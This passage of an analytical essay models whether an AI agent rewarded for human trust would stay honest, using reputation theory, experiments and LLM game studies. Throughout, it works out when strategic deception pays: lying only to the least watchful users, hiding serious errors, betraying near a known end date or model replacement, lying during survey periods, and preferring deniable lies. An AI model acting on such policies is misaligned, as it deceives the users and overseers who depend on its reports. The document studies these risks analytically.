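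Pyae's result is a good reason not to assume that f collapses as trust grows. But it compares different people at one moment, using one survey question for trust and one for checking, so it can't show what a single client does after two years of receiving correct figures. The experiments with real choices are closer to that situation. They suggest that f falls, but nobody has yet measured by how much over a long relationship.

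### The same lie told to thousands

An AI system may tell the same lie to many people, and only one of them has to notice for it to be found out. Kirchner and von Wendt quote the old saying that you can't fool all people all the time. Suppose each of 10,000 users independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of catching the lie. On average, ten will catch it, and the chance that nobody does is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

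A large audience also raises the value of a. One client who finds a wrong figure can't tell a slip from a lie, but someone who collects ten wrong figures from ten clients can see whether they tend to make the bookkeeper look good. If slips are equally likely to make it look good or bad, ten slips will all make it look good only about once in a thousand times.

These calculations assume that users check independently. Some of the errors in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* were "zombie statistics", false numbers that even reputable sources repeat. If a lie matches a popular error, any number of checks could fail to expose it.

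The agent can also choose whom to lie to:

| Who hears the lie | Each user's chance of catching it | Chance that anyone catches it |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 users | 0.1% | over 99.99% |
| 100 typical users | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| The 100 least likely to notice | 0.01% | 1% |

Lying only to the 100 least watchful users wins a hundredth as much trust as lying to everyone, but it cuts the expected number of discoveries to a thousandth. Having many users therefore protects people only against lies that the agent tells to all of them. Such targeting is a practical worry because language models have learned in training to single out susceptible users.

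A lie that ten users catch may still increase the agent's total trust if they tell no one else. If the lie raises trust by 1 point with each of the 10,000 users but lowers it by 60 points with each user who learns of it, the agent gains trust overall until about 167 users know. Whether that many users learn of the lie therefore matters more than whether anyone discovers it.

Word of a lie does spread in some places. Buyers on eBay see what earlier buyers thought, and *When Should I Trust This?* found that looking at what other internet users had said was among the most common ways to check a chatbot. But *Fact-check?* (2026) cites an analysis of 169,137 exchanges with Grok, a chatbot that people on the social network X ask whether posts are true. Its answers often reached only small audiences, and the posts people asked about overlapped little with those that carried the site's public corrections.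 Word of a lie in a private chat is even harder to spread, because other users can't see what the agent said and may have heard something different. Public reviews would help, but Perret and colleagues point out that reviews also need checking and that language models make convincing fakes easy to produce.

### Whether greater ability helps the liar or the checker

One view is that a more capable agent will get away with more lies, because it can predict which claims people will check, keep its stories consistent and fit each lie to what the listener already believes. The user who caught the false claims about Italian comics was better informed about the comics than the model, and fewer users will have that advantage as models improve.

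The opposite view is that lying gets harder as the world around the liar becomes more capable. Kirchner and von Wendt argue that deception is harder to keep up when an agent depends on many other people, institutions and systems, which may compare what they have been told. Checking is also getting cheaper. *Fact-check?* cites a count of more than 1.5 million English-language requests to Grok and another AI service, Perplexity, to check facts on X between February and September 2025. On 188 posts, an older version of Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9 per cent of the time, while the professionals agreed with each other 59.3 per cent of the time, so an almost free check was about as good as an expensive one. But the low agreement among professionals also means that, on many claims, a liar could find somebody to back it.

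A more capable agent also has more trouble passing off a lie as an honest mistake. Suppose the bookkeeper lies in 1 per cent of its reports and makes honest mistakes in 9 per cent. A client who knows these rates should put the chance that a wrong report is a lie at 10 per cent. If the bookkeeper improves until it makes mistakes in only 1 per cent of reports, that chance rises to 50 per cent. It could make its lies easier to excuse by adding harmless mistakes on purpose, but this would hurt its reputation for skill. Greater ability also brings an honest agent under more suspicion when it does make a mistake.

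Which view is right probably depends on what the lie is about. Bank balances, tax deadlines and the number of invoices opened all leave records that a program can compare with the bookkeeper's claims, so better technology should make lies about them harder to sustain. No such records exist for the claim that a business plan is promising, or for the bookkeeper's account of why it recommended one supplier over another. With lies like these, greater ability seems to help the liar more. An agent that learns this will report bank balances truthfully and lie about business plans, and a value of f measured on bank balances will be far too high for the lies it still tells.

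## Add up trust over time under honest and deceptive policies

A lie about a bank balance may last only until the next statement arrives, while one about a business plan may never be discovered. To decide whether either lie is worth telling, the agent has to compare the trust it gains now with the trust it might lose in every later period. It can make this comparison with a short formula if trust changes over time in a simple enough way.

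### The basic comparison

Measure trust on a scale from 0 to 1. An honest agent receives H in every period. A deceptive agent receives D in every period until someone exposes it, which happens with probability q per period, and R in every period after that. One unit of trust per period for ever is worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − δ). The honest total is therefore

H / (1 − δ).

Call the deceptive total V. The agent gets D now. By the next period, either someone has exposed it and it gets R for ever, or it is back where it started and its future is again worth V:

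V = D + δ[(1 − q)V + qR/(1 − δ)]

Solving for V gives

V = [D + δqR/(1 − δ)] / [1 − δ(1 − q)].

If exposure lowers trust at all (R < H), the honest total is larger when

(D − H) / (H − R) < δq / (1 − δ).

The left side is the gain from one period of lying divided by the loss from one period of exposure. On the right, δ/(1 − δ) is the combined weight of all future periods, and q is the chance of losing trust during those periods.

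The same condition applies to a single lie. The agent gains D − H today and, with probability q, loses H − R in every later period. So if one lie is better than honesty in this model, lying in every period is too. Occasional lying can be the best policy only when some lies are more tempting than others.

Suppose H = 0.70, D = 0.80 and R = 0.40. The left side is then 0.10/0.30, or one third, and honesty wins if the exposure probability is above these values:

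| Discount factor (δ) | Honesty wins if q exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 0.34% |

At δ = 0.95, honesty earns 14.0 in total. Deception earns 12.1 if q is 5 per cent and 14.7 if q is 1 per cent.

Economists have long used this reasoning to explain why firms keep promises that no court can enforce. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) considered a firm that promises high quality but can save money once by delivering low quality. If it does, every customer finds out and stops buying high-quality goods from it. The firm therefore keeps its promise only if the future profit it would lose is worth more than the saving. Under perfect competition, prices just cover costs, so there may be no such profit to lose and the firm cheats. Customers who want high quality therefore have to pay extra for it. For a trust-rewarded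 agent, H − R corresponds to that extra payment. If people trusted an honest agent no more than a known liar, the agent would have nothing to lose by lying.

### What the formula says about the five-step argument

If trust recovers fully and at once, R equals H, exposure costs nothing, and deception wins whenever D is larger than H. Nearly full recovery is almost as bad for honesty. With H, D and δ = 0.95 as above, the threshold for q depends on R like this:

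| Trust after exposure (R) | Honesty wins if q exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75% |
| 0.40 | 1.8% |
| 0.60 | 5.3% |
| 0.69 | 53% |

Even if trust recovers fully, the period of low trust is still a penalty. If trust stayed at 0.40 for 14 months and then returned to 0.70, an agent with a monthly δ of 0.99 would need q above 2.6 per cent instead of 0.34 per cent.

If D is below H, honesty is the better policy at any discount factor, however impatient the agent is, because lying earns less trust than honesty even before anyone finds out. This could happen if the reward depends on the agent's answers matching facts that people already know.

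The trust asymmetry alone doesn't determine whether honesty is the better policy. In the first example, exposure lowers trust three times as much as lying raises it, yet an agent with δ = 0.5 does better by lying if q is 20 per cent. Honesty can also be the better policy without the asymmetry. If exposure lowered trust by only 0.10, as much as lying raises it, an agent with δ = 0.95 would still do better by being honest whenever q was above 5.3 per cent, because the gain would last for one period and the loss for every period after it. How long the loss lasts can therefore matter more than how large it is.

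The formula counts only one chance of exposure for each lie, but many lies leave records that could expose them later. Suppose the bookkeeper's false claim to have checked all 400 invoices has a 1 per cent chance of being exposed each month for as long as the log exists. At δ = 0.95, this is as damaging as a 17 per cent chance of immediate exposure, which supports the claim that trust based on lies becomes less secure over time. However, the client may also trust the bookkeeper more until the lie is exposed. If that gain lasts exactly until then, the two effects cancel and the original formula applies again.

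### A calculation with measured trust

The figures so far are invented, but Schweitzer and colleagues measured the effect of false promises in a trust game. These promises made a player's chance of passing money 0.35 higher at first and an estimated 0.37 lower in the long run.

Suppose that a lie nobody exposes gains 0.35 once and costs nothing, while an exposed lie also brings the later losses, which began two rounds after the gain. The agent breaks even when

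0.35 = q × [0.15δ² + 0.30δ³ + 0.36δ⁴ + 0.37δ⁵/(1 − δ)].

Honesty wins above these discount factors:

| Chance of exposure | Break-even δ | Total weight of all periods, 1/(1 − δ) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.66 | about 3 |
| 50% | 0.75 | about 4 |
| 10% | 0.92 | about 12 |
| 1% | 0.99 | about 97 |

The last column shows roughly how many periods ahead the agent has to care about for honesty to be its best strategy. If exposure is certain, even a fairly impatient agent should be honest. If only one lie in a hundred is exposed, the agent has to look about a hundred periods ahead.

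This calculation is an illustration, and its results for small q depend almost entirely on a long run that nobody observed. The three measured losses add up to 0.81. If trust then recovered fully, a lie with less than a 43 per cent chance of exposure would be expected to gain more trust than it lost, however patient the agent was. The calculation also leaves out the gain from the first of the two false promises. The rate at which players passed money was about 0.26 higher in each of the first two rounds, and counting both rounds raises the break-even discount factor δ from 0.66 to about 0.74 when exposure is certain.

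### The most tempting lie decides

Real lies differ in what they gain and how likely they are to come out. Lasting honesty requires that for every lie the agent could tell,

gain from the lie < its chance of exposure × (H − R) × δ/(1 − δ).

H is now the average trust an honest agent receives. The agent can choose which lies to tell, so it could still gain from lying even if the average lie fails this test.

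Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, derived a similar condition for informal promises in business, such as a bonus for good work that no court could verify. The boss is most tempted to break the promise when the largest bonus is due. The promise is credible only if the future relationship is worth more to the boss than the gain from not paying that bonus. If it isn't, reliably paying smaller bonuses doesn't make the promise credible.

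For the bookkeeper, the largest temptation probably comes after a serious error. Take δ = 0.95 per month and the same H, D and R, with a 5 per cent chance of exposure for each month of everyday lies such as overclaiming. Suppose that the bookkeeper makes a serious error in 4 per cent of months. If it admits the error, trust drops from 0.70 to 0.40, as far as after an exposed lie, but a tenth of the gap closes each month. The total cost is

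0.30 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 2.07,

or about three months of normal trust. If the bookkeeper hides the error, there is a 20 per cent chance that someone finds out, in which case trust stays at 0.40 for good. The totals are:

| Policy | Total trust at δ = 0.95 | Total trust at δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 12.3 | 59.0 |
| Honest except about serious errors | 13.2 | 56.7 |
| Deceptive throughout | 11.8 | 46.0 |

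At δ = 0.95, permanent honesty beats constant deception but loses to hiding the occasional serious error. Permanent honesty would become the best policy if hidden errors came out more than about half the time, or if admitting an error initially lowered trust by less than about 0.14. For the more patient agent in the last column, admitting errors is already the better policy at the assumed exposure rate, because hidden errors need to come out only about 15 per cent of the time for honesty to win.

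It is therefore worth measuring how much trust the agent loses by admitting the worst errors it is likely to make. Experiments in which a chatbot corrects a common myth about spinach are weak evidence of how much trust an AI bookkeeper would lose by admitting an error that cost a client thousands.

Temptation can also vary with outside conditions. Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, found that firms that tacitly keep prices high are often most tempted to undercut each other when demand is strong. They can sustain the arrangement by lowering prices somewhat at those times, which reduces what a firm would gain by cheating. A bookkeeper could do something similar by reporting errors while they are small, before any becomes serious enough to be worth hiding.

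A clean record gives little evidence of how the agent will handle temptations it hasn't yet faced. Klein, in *Why Hold-Ups Occur*, explains that businesses break promises when market conditions change enough that keeping them is no longer profitable. In the same way, a bookkeeper may report every small error for five years and then hide the first large one, without any change in their goals.

*An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021) created such a moment in a game of twenty periods, in which the fifth counted for more than the others. Some senders always told the truth, while others had goals opposed to the receiver's. About a quarter of the time, the hostile senders told the truth until the important period and then lied. This tactic had a higher expected payoff than the others players used. Most receivers who had seen no lie before that period were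 not especially cautious in it. The experiment shows how well an honest start can help one important lie succeed, although the hostile senders wanted to mislead people rather than win their trust.

### When honest trust grows slowly

In the formula, the honest agent has its full trust from the first day. If honest agents gain trust slowly, a liar who gains it faster has an advantage. Suppose an honest newcomer starts at 0.40 and closes a tenth of the gap to 0.70 each month, while a liar reaches 0.80 at once. At δ = 0.95, honesty then wins only if the exposure probability is above 5.4 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent when the honest agent starts with its full trust. At δ = 0.99, the threshold rises only from 0.34 to 0.47 per cent, because later months count for more and the slow start is a small part of the total.

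Chatbots may not have this problem. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites a review by Glikson and Woolley which found that trust in virtual AI systems tends to start high and fall with use, possibly because people expect too much at first. An honest chatbot might then lose trust as it corrects those expectations, while a deceptive one could sustain them for longer. The agent would be tempted mainly to hide its limitations, starting with the first conversation.

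As trust grows, q tends to fall, but the agent also has more to lose. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) compared simulated customers who started with low and high trust in a language-model agent. When agents lied without being told to, the lies succeeded about 18 per cent of the time with the distrustful customers and 58 per cent with the trusting ones. The trusting customers also detected lies less often, but lost more trust in the end. These simulations can't show which effect is stronger with real people.

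### A known end date

An agent that knows when its rewards will stop has less to lose as that date approaches. In the last period, it has no later trust to lose if it is exposed, so it should lie if D is larger than H. One period earlier, it risks only one period of later trust, two periods earlier it risks two, and so on.

This example keeps the same H, D and R, and assumes that the agent weighs every month equally and that clients don't foresee the betrayal. The agent does best by switching to deception for the last six months if q is 5 per cent a month, or for the last 29 months if q is 1 per cent. This late-betrayal policy is better than lasting honesty here, even though the agent's only goal is trust.

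People can respond to an end date too. When Schweitzer and colleagues announced that the next round of their game would be the last, players passed money significantly less often than in the round before, even though their partners had been fair for four rounds. *The Confidence Game* (2026) mathematically models agents that report their confidence to a user, who then decides whether to delegate. In this model, honest reporting cannot be an equilibrium in the final period.

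Language models respond to a known last round in very different ways. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play games that included a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, where each player earns more in any single round by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54 per cent of the time through round nine and never in round ten. In its recorded reasoning, it referred to trust and reputation until the last round, then to strategy and defection. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in round ten, while GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round. Cooperating isn't the same as telling the truth, and none of these models was a trust-rewarded agent, but the results suggest that quite different policies can produce a good record before a known end date.

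Hiding the number of rounds seems to help sustain cooperation. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models played 15 rounds of the same kind of game without knowing how many there would be, and cooperation stayed at about 89 to 95 per cent through the last round. The models and prompts differed from Affonso's, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the number of rounds.

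A random end works like a lower discount factor. If the relationship has a chance e of ending after each period, δ becomes δ × (1 − e). With δ = 0.95 and a 10 per cent chance that the client leaves each month, δ falls to 0.855, and honesty is the better policy in the first example only if q is above 5.7 per cent, instead of 1.8. Some language models behave roughly as this predicts. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Gemini models defected unconditionally once the chance of the game ending reached 75 per cent per round. But OpenAI models became more forgiving as that chance rose from 10 to 25 per cent, which the theory doesn't predict.

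Even with no end date, an agent can gain by behaving well until people expect it to continue and then switching. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, studied opponents who predict a player's next move from how often the player has made each move before. They define the deception bonus as the extra payoff from the best such trick, compared with the best fixed strategy. They proved that finding even a roughly optimal trick against one standard kind of learner is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. But an agent needs only a trick that increases its payoff, and such a trick may be much easier to find.

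### New versions and lasting brands

Companies replace AI models often, and each replacement can act as an end date and cut short the punishment for lying. Klein and Leffler assumed that a cheating firm couldn't start again in the same industry under a new name, but an AI company can retire a distrusted model and release another.

Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, tested how much an announced update helps. Their 300 participants classified shapes or animals with an AI that was accurate at first, then made many errors, and finally became accurate again. Participants who read before the last phase that the model had been updated ended up trusting it more than they had before the errors. An apology worked less well, and a denial did worse than saying nothing.

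If an update also restored the trust lost through a lie, the loss would last only until the next release. For an agent with a monthly δ of 0.99, a lie followed by six months of low trust would be worthwhile in the first example if its chance of exposure was below about 5.8 per cent. With permanent punishment, the threshold was 0.34 per cent. But Pareek and colleagues' participants saw plain errors, which an update can obviously fix. People might be slower to believe that an update had made a lying system honest.

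*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites work by Zhang and others which found that users often keep trusting a system after an update makes it worse. Affonso found that cooperation can change greatly between models from the same company. It fell from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3 per cent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash. A dishonest new version could therefore inherit trust that an honest one had earned, which would look to the client like a late betrayal even though neither version had planned one.

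The trust-maximiser proposal includes a possible remedy, which is to count trust in a brand instead of a particular machine. If the bookkeeper's reward includes trust in its successors, being caught in a deception after it retires still lowers that reward. Klein and Leffler explain some advertising similarly, saying that a firm would lose the money it has sunk into its name if it cheated. But counting trust in the brand makes no difference if each version's reward stops when that version does. An agent rewarded for trust in a brand might also buy products that people already trust and put its own name on them.

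Some of the damage from a lie may spread to other brands of AI. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, had people read about an assistant that deliberately installed harmful software at work as an excuse for falling behind. Readers thought worse of the morals of AIs in general when the assistant was a named AI, but they didn't think worse of humans in general when it was a named human. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites a "one bad apple" effect, in which poor performance by one algorithm makes people less willing to use unrelated ones.

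This spillover means a new name may not fully protect an exposed liar, but it also weakens the reward for honesty. If people blame every AI for one system's lie, an honest agent loses trust through no fault of its own, and H moves closer to R. Klein and Leffler point to the same problem among firms. When customers can't tell which firm made a product, quality falls because the whole industry shares the losses from one firm's cheating. An agent has the strongest reason to be honest when its brand outlasts each version and clients can tell that brand apart from others.

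## Allow for people who expect the agent to deceive later

An agent whose brand outlasts each version has a strong reason to be honest, and clients who understand this may trust it more. They may also foresee when that reason will end. In the calculations so far, trust rose after good behaviour and fell when deception was exposed, whatever people thought the agent wanted. In economists' models of reputation, by contrast, the audience knows that the agent may be honest or opportunistic and works out what each type would do. It changes its mind about the agent only when it sees something that one type would do more often than the other.

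### What a clean record proves

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) built one of the first such models to explain why a chain store might fight price wars. The chain faces a series of possible rivals, one town at a time. If a rival opens a shop, the chain can tolerate it or start a price war, which loses money for both. The chain has no reason to fight the last rival, since nobody is left to scare off. The rivals can foresee this, so fighting the second-last one is pointless too, and the same reasoning runs back to the first town. Every rival should therefore open a shop, and the chain should never fight. Reinhard Selten called this the chain-store paradox because the prediction seems so unreasonable.

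Kreps and Wilson resolved it with a small doubt. Suppose the rivals think there is a 10 per cent chance that the chain enjoys price wars and always fights. An ordinary chain now has a reason to fight early rivals, because it can pass for the kind that enjoys it. In Kreps and Wilson's worked example, no rival comes in until three towns are left, however many there were at the start. When one finally does, an ordinary chain fights with probability one third. If it fights, Bayes' rule gives the next rival's belief that the chain enjoys price wars:

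0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 1/3) = 0.25

A second fight would raise it to 0.50. Even if the initial chance were only one in a thousand, rivals would stay out until nine towns were left. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied the same problem in a companion paper that gives more detail about how firms work.

The same arithmetic applies to a bookkeeper that reports its own serious errors. If honest bookkeepers always report them and opportunists do so a third of the time, one report raises a client's belief in the bookkeeper's honesty from 10 to 25 per cent. But if clients expect opportunists to report every error for now to look honest, the report is no evidence either way, and the belief stays at 10 per cent.

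Those clients would still rely on the next report, because they expect even an opportunist to tell the truth for now. A reward that counts reliance would therefore be high, while a reward based on the survey question "Is this bookkeeper honest at heart?" would stay low for years. An honest agent with a perfect record could not change that until it resisted a temptation that an opportunist would give in to.

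### An enemy that waits for the important moment

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) applies this kind of reasoning to people whose motives are uncertain. An adviser may be a friend, who wants what the listener wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. Advisers become credible only by giving accurate and useful advice, so an enemy also gives such advice while little is at stake, then lies once a lie can do enough damage. According to Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), the adviser in this and related models usually builds trust first and then exploits it, which permanently destroys that trust.

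A two-round example shows when an enemy gains more by waiting to lie. In each round, the adviser says whether some fact is true, and the client bets by choosing a number between 0 (surely false) and 1 (surely true). The client loses the square of the error, and if the adviser is an enemy, it gains whatever the client loses. The second round counts w times as much as the first. Suppose the client thinks the adviser is a friend with probability F, and expects an enemy to wait until the second round to lie.

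- If the enemy lies at once, the client believes it completely, and the enemy gains 1. The client then ignores it and bets 0.5 in the second round, which brings the enemy another 0.25w.
- If the enemy waits, it gains nothing in the first round. In the second, the client bets F on a false statement, and the enemy gains F²w.

For F above one half, waiting is better when w is greater than 1/(F² − 0.25):

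| Client's belief that the adviser is a friend (F) | The enemy waits if the second round counts more than |
|---|---|
| 60% | 9.1 times as much |
| 70% | 4.2 times as much |
| 90% | 1.8 times as much |

A trusting client therefore gives an enemy more reason to wait.

Sobel's enemy wants the client to make a mistake, while an agent rewarded only for trust gains nothing from one. But its reward may still count some periods more than others, for instance if its owner bases most of the reward on an annual survey. With the figures used before (honest trust of 0.70, 0.80 while lying, 0.40 after exposure, a discount factor of 0.95 and a 5 per cent chance of exposure), one lie lowers expected discounted future reward by 0.05 × 0.30 × 19 = 0.285 and adds 0.10 in an ordinary period. Lying therefore increases total expected reward in any period that counts more than about 2.9 times as much as the others.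 So an agent that wants only trust could still be honest all year and lie in the week of the survey.

### One important period out of twenty

Ettinger and Jehiel based their twenty-period experiment on Sobel's model. In the baseline version, ten receivers faced eight human senders, who gained by misleading them, and two computer programs that always told the truth. After every period, the receivers learned whether the message had been true. The fifth period counted five times as much as any other.

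About 28 per cent of human senders told the truth for four periods and lied in the fifth, compared with the 14 per cent or so who would have done so if everyone reasoned perfectly. Senders who used this tactic earned 361 points on average over the first five periods, while those who lied earlier earned 292. If everyone reasoned perfectly, the tactic would have earned no more than the others in use, because receivers would have seen it coming.

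The receivers should have been much more careful. Out of 100 senders, about 22 were people who would lie for the first time in the fifth period, and 20 were truthful programs. After four true messages, the fifth was therefore more likely than not to be false, but the receivers' guesses implied that they put the chance at about 29 per cent. Among receivers who had seen no lie, 57 per cent became steadily more trusting through the fifth period, and only 24 per cent became more trusting and then turned cautious in that period.

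Ettinger and Jehiel have a plausible explanation. Receivers knew that human senders lied about half the time overall, and many seem to have assumed that a human had a 50 per cent chance of lying in every period. On that assumption, four true messages in a row raise the probability that the sender is a program from 20 to 80 per cent, and the chance of a lie in the fifth period falls to 10 per cent. The data fit a model in which three-quarters of the players reason this crudely.

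The experimenters also varied the game. These are the shares of human senders who lied for the first time in the fifth period:

| Version | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 14% | 28% |
| Programs make up 10% of senders instead of 20% | 8% | 25% |
| Fifth period counts ten times as much | 18% | 19% |
| Receivers know what human senders want | 14% | 19% |
| Game ends after the fifth period | 14% | 5% |

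The last row is awkward, because neither perfect reasoning nor the cruder kind explains it.

Receivers learned from being deceived. When they knew what the senders wanted, the betrayal tactic earned clearly more in the first two plays of the game, but not in the last three. In that version, 57 per cent of receivers who had already experienced the tactic turned cautious in the fifth period, compared with 16 per cent of those who hadn't. An AI system with a steady supply of new users would keep meeting people who haven't yet learned to be cautious.

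The results about receivers probably apply better to a trust-rewarded agent than the results about senders do. Except in the shortest version, each human sender had to tell between 9 and 11 lies in twenty messages, so nobody could choose lasting honesty. A trust-rewarded agent, unlike these senders, would also be willing to pass for one of the truthful programs indefinitely.

### What patience guarantees

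Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved in 1989 that a patient agent can earn nearly as much as if it could publicly bind itself to the course of action that suits it best. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 9*, sets out the conditions, which in this setting are:

- Each client deals with the agent once and does what is best for themselves.
- Clients can see everything the agent did before.
- They think there is some chance, however small, that the agent is of a type that always acts in this way.
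- The agent's discount factor is close enough to 1.

To illustrate the proof, suppose clients rely on the bookkeeper only if they are at least 80 per cent sure that its next report will be true, and initially see a 1 per cent chance that it is committed to honesty. Each time they are less than 80 per cent sure and the report proves true, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability they assign to this commitment by at least 1/0.8 = 1.25. Since that probability can't exceed 100 per cent, this can happen in at most 20 periods. Clients rely on the bookkeeper in all the others.

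In the worst case, those 20 periods all come at the start. An agent with a discount factor of 0.95 is then guaranteed only 36 per cent of the reward it would get if clients always relied on it. The guaranteed share rises to 82 per cent with a factor of 0.99 and 98 per cent with 0.999.

The theorem supports the five-step argument when the reward counts reliance, because it holds even if clients start out almost certain that the agent is an opportunist. It doesn't support the argument when the agent is rewarded for a reputation as an honest type. As Wolitzky points out, steady behaviour convinces clients only that the behaviour will continue, which they may believe of an opportunist too. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent will be honest, because it gives only the least that the agent can earn, and occasional lies might earn more.

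The second condition can easily fail. Clients who distrust a bookkeeper may never hire it, and then there are no reports for anyone to check. The first condition matters too, because the guarantee can disappear when a single client stays for years and thinks ahead. Such a client may suspect that the bookkeeper will be honest only until the client relies on it fully. As long as the client holds back, every true report fits this suspicion just as well as it fits lasting honesty, so no number of true reports can remove the suspicion.

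### Why false reputations fade

Clients in the 1989 theorem see exactly what the agent did. Fudenberg and Levine extended it in 1992 to clients who see only noisy results, such as figures that may be wrong through either bad luck or dishonesty. But Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, found that noise undermines reputation in the long run. If the agent is only pretending to be committed, the audience will eventually find out, with probability 1, provided that:

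- any result could follow from any behaviour;
- enough results would let the audience tell one behaviour from another;
- the audience has a single best response to the behaviour the agent is imitating;
- this behaviour would not be an equilibrium if the two sides met only once.

This is because small lapses do little damage to a good reputation. Suppose honest bookkeepers produce a wrong figure in 10 per cent of months and cheating ones in 30 per cent. A wrong figure lowers a client's belief in the bookkeeper's honesty from 50 to 25 per cent, but only from 99 to 97 per cent. A bookkeeper with an excellent reputation can therefore cheat now and then and lose almost no trust. As the cheating continues, wrong figures become more frequent than an honest bookkeeper's would be, and clients eventually notice.

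This holds for any discount factor below 1, so patience doesn't prevent it. It is consistent with Fudenberg and Levine's theorem, which is about the agent's total reward as seen from the start. That total depends mostly on the early periods, while Cripps and colleagues describe what happens eventually. A very patient agent may keep up the pretence for a long time before dropping it.

This result doesn't apply to a trust-rewarded agent that gains nothing from a lapse. It depends on the agent being tempted in each period, and a trust-rewarded agent is tempted to lie only if the lie immediately raises measured trust. An agent rewarded for flattering answers always has that temptation, but one rewarded only for how accurate its past figures proved to be may have none, so its good reputation could last.

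Noise also does less harm if people think the agent might change. Wolitzky describes work by Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson in which a new type has a small chance of replacing the agent in every period. The audience then never becomes certain of the agent's type, so lapses continue to hurt the agent, and a version of the guarantee applies at every date. Frequent software updates might work this way. They let a company leave a bad record behind, but they also give clients a reason to keep watching a system that has behaved well for years.

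Short memories can instead produce a cycle of betrayal. In a model by Liu and Skrzypacz, people see only the last few periods of the agent's record. Trust grows gradually after each betrayal, and the agent betrays them again as soon as the visible record is clean. A review site that shows only the past year could produce such a cycle if the agent gains from betrayal. An agent that wants only trust would have no reason to start one unless the lie itself raised its rating.

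### Honest promises that sound like lies

A reputation for honesty can be more useful than a reputation for always doing the same thing. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020), in *A Reputation for Honesty*, give the example of a firm whose costs vary. When customers trust the firm, it earns 1 by delivering high quality in a period when costs are low and loses 1 by doing so when they are high. If costs are low in 70 per cent of periods, a firm known for always delivering high quality earns 0.4 on average. A firm known for keeping its word can promise high quality only when costs are low, admit to low quality the rest of the time, and earn 0.7 on average.

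However, customers may not believe the promise. Suppose they think that opportunists promise high quality more often than honest firms do. An honest firm would then look like an opportunist if it promised high quality, so it promises low quality instead, and nobody buys. Since honest firms have stopped promising high quality, the customers' suspicion is correct. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that a patient firm can get stuck in this situation when all its options are always available.

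They also prove that a little uncertainty about the firm's options removes the trap. If an honest firm can sometimes deliver only high quality, it has to promise high quality at those times, so customers can't take the promise as a sure sign of a liar. Each time the firm keeps a promise that customers doubted, its reputation improves. In the example, suppose that in 1 per cent of periods the firm can deliver only high quality, and in another 1 per cent only low quality. A patient firm then earns at least 0.67, provided that customers can see whether it kept its earlier promises.

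The advantage over a fixed habit comes from the firm's costs, so it mostly disappears for an agent that cares only about trust. Such an agent could still fall into the trap, because the trap depends on what people think a liar would say. An honest recommendation of the premium tax service draws suspicion for the same reason.

### Partial honesty

An agent that could commit to any behaviour would not necessarily choose honesty. Suppose the bookkeeper earns something whenever a client buys its maker's premium tax service, which 30 per cent of clients need. If it always tells the truth, 30 per cent buy. If it could publicly commit to a rule, it would recommend the service to everyone who needs it and to three-sevenths of those who don't. Each recommendation would then have a one in two chance of being right. That is just enough for clients to follow it if they gain as much from a right purchase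 as they lose from a wrong one, so 60 per cent would buy.

Pei (2020), in *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost*, asks how close an agent can get to this without a binding rule. In his model, senders dislike lying to different degrees, and receivers can see how earlier recommendations turned out but not how much the sender dislikes lying. Suppose clients think the bookkeeper might dislike telling a lie as much as losing up to 80 per cent of the value of a sale. A patient bookkeeper that doesn't mind lying at all can then sell to as many as 56 per cent of clients. It alternates between exploiting its reputation and rebuilding it by telling the truth. A bookkeeper that dislikes lying the most earns no more than it would by being completely honest.

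A trust-rewarded agent gains nothing from the extra sales. But if its reward is the share of its recommendations that clients follow, it loses nothing either, because clients follow every recommendation under both policies. Being more honest than clients require doesn't increase this reward, so even a slight interest in sales would be enough to make the agent choose partial honesty.

People move towards a similar compromise when they have a reputation to protect. In *The Way People Lie in Markets*, Tergiman and Villeval (2021) had project managers look at three cards, each with a 50 per cent chance of showing a star, and tell an investor how many stars there were. An investment paid off only if a randomly chosen card had a star. Both players saw that card. A manager who announced three stars when there were none was certain to be caught, but one who announced two could never be caught, because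 both a star and a blank fit that claim.

Over 92 per cent of participants lied at least once. When managers met a new investor each time, up to 97 per cent of those who lied told lies that the card could expose. When they kept the same investor, these lies became infrequent, but deniable lies were as common as before. Investors often refused to give more money to managers they had caught lying, and managers who told only deniable lies earned more.

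Managers in the experiment profited when investors trusted them with money, and they had no need to betray anyone later. An agent rewarded for reliance is in nearly the same position, so the experiment is better evidence about such an agent than most of the theory is. It suggests that a wary audience changes which lies the agent tells more than whether it lies.

### When concern for reputation makes advice useless

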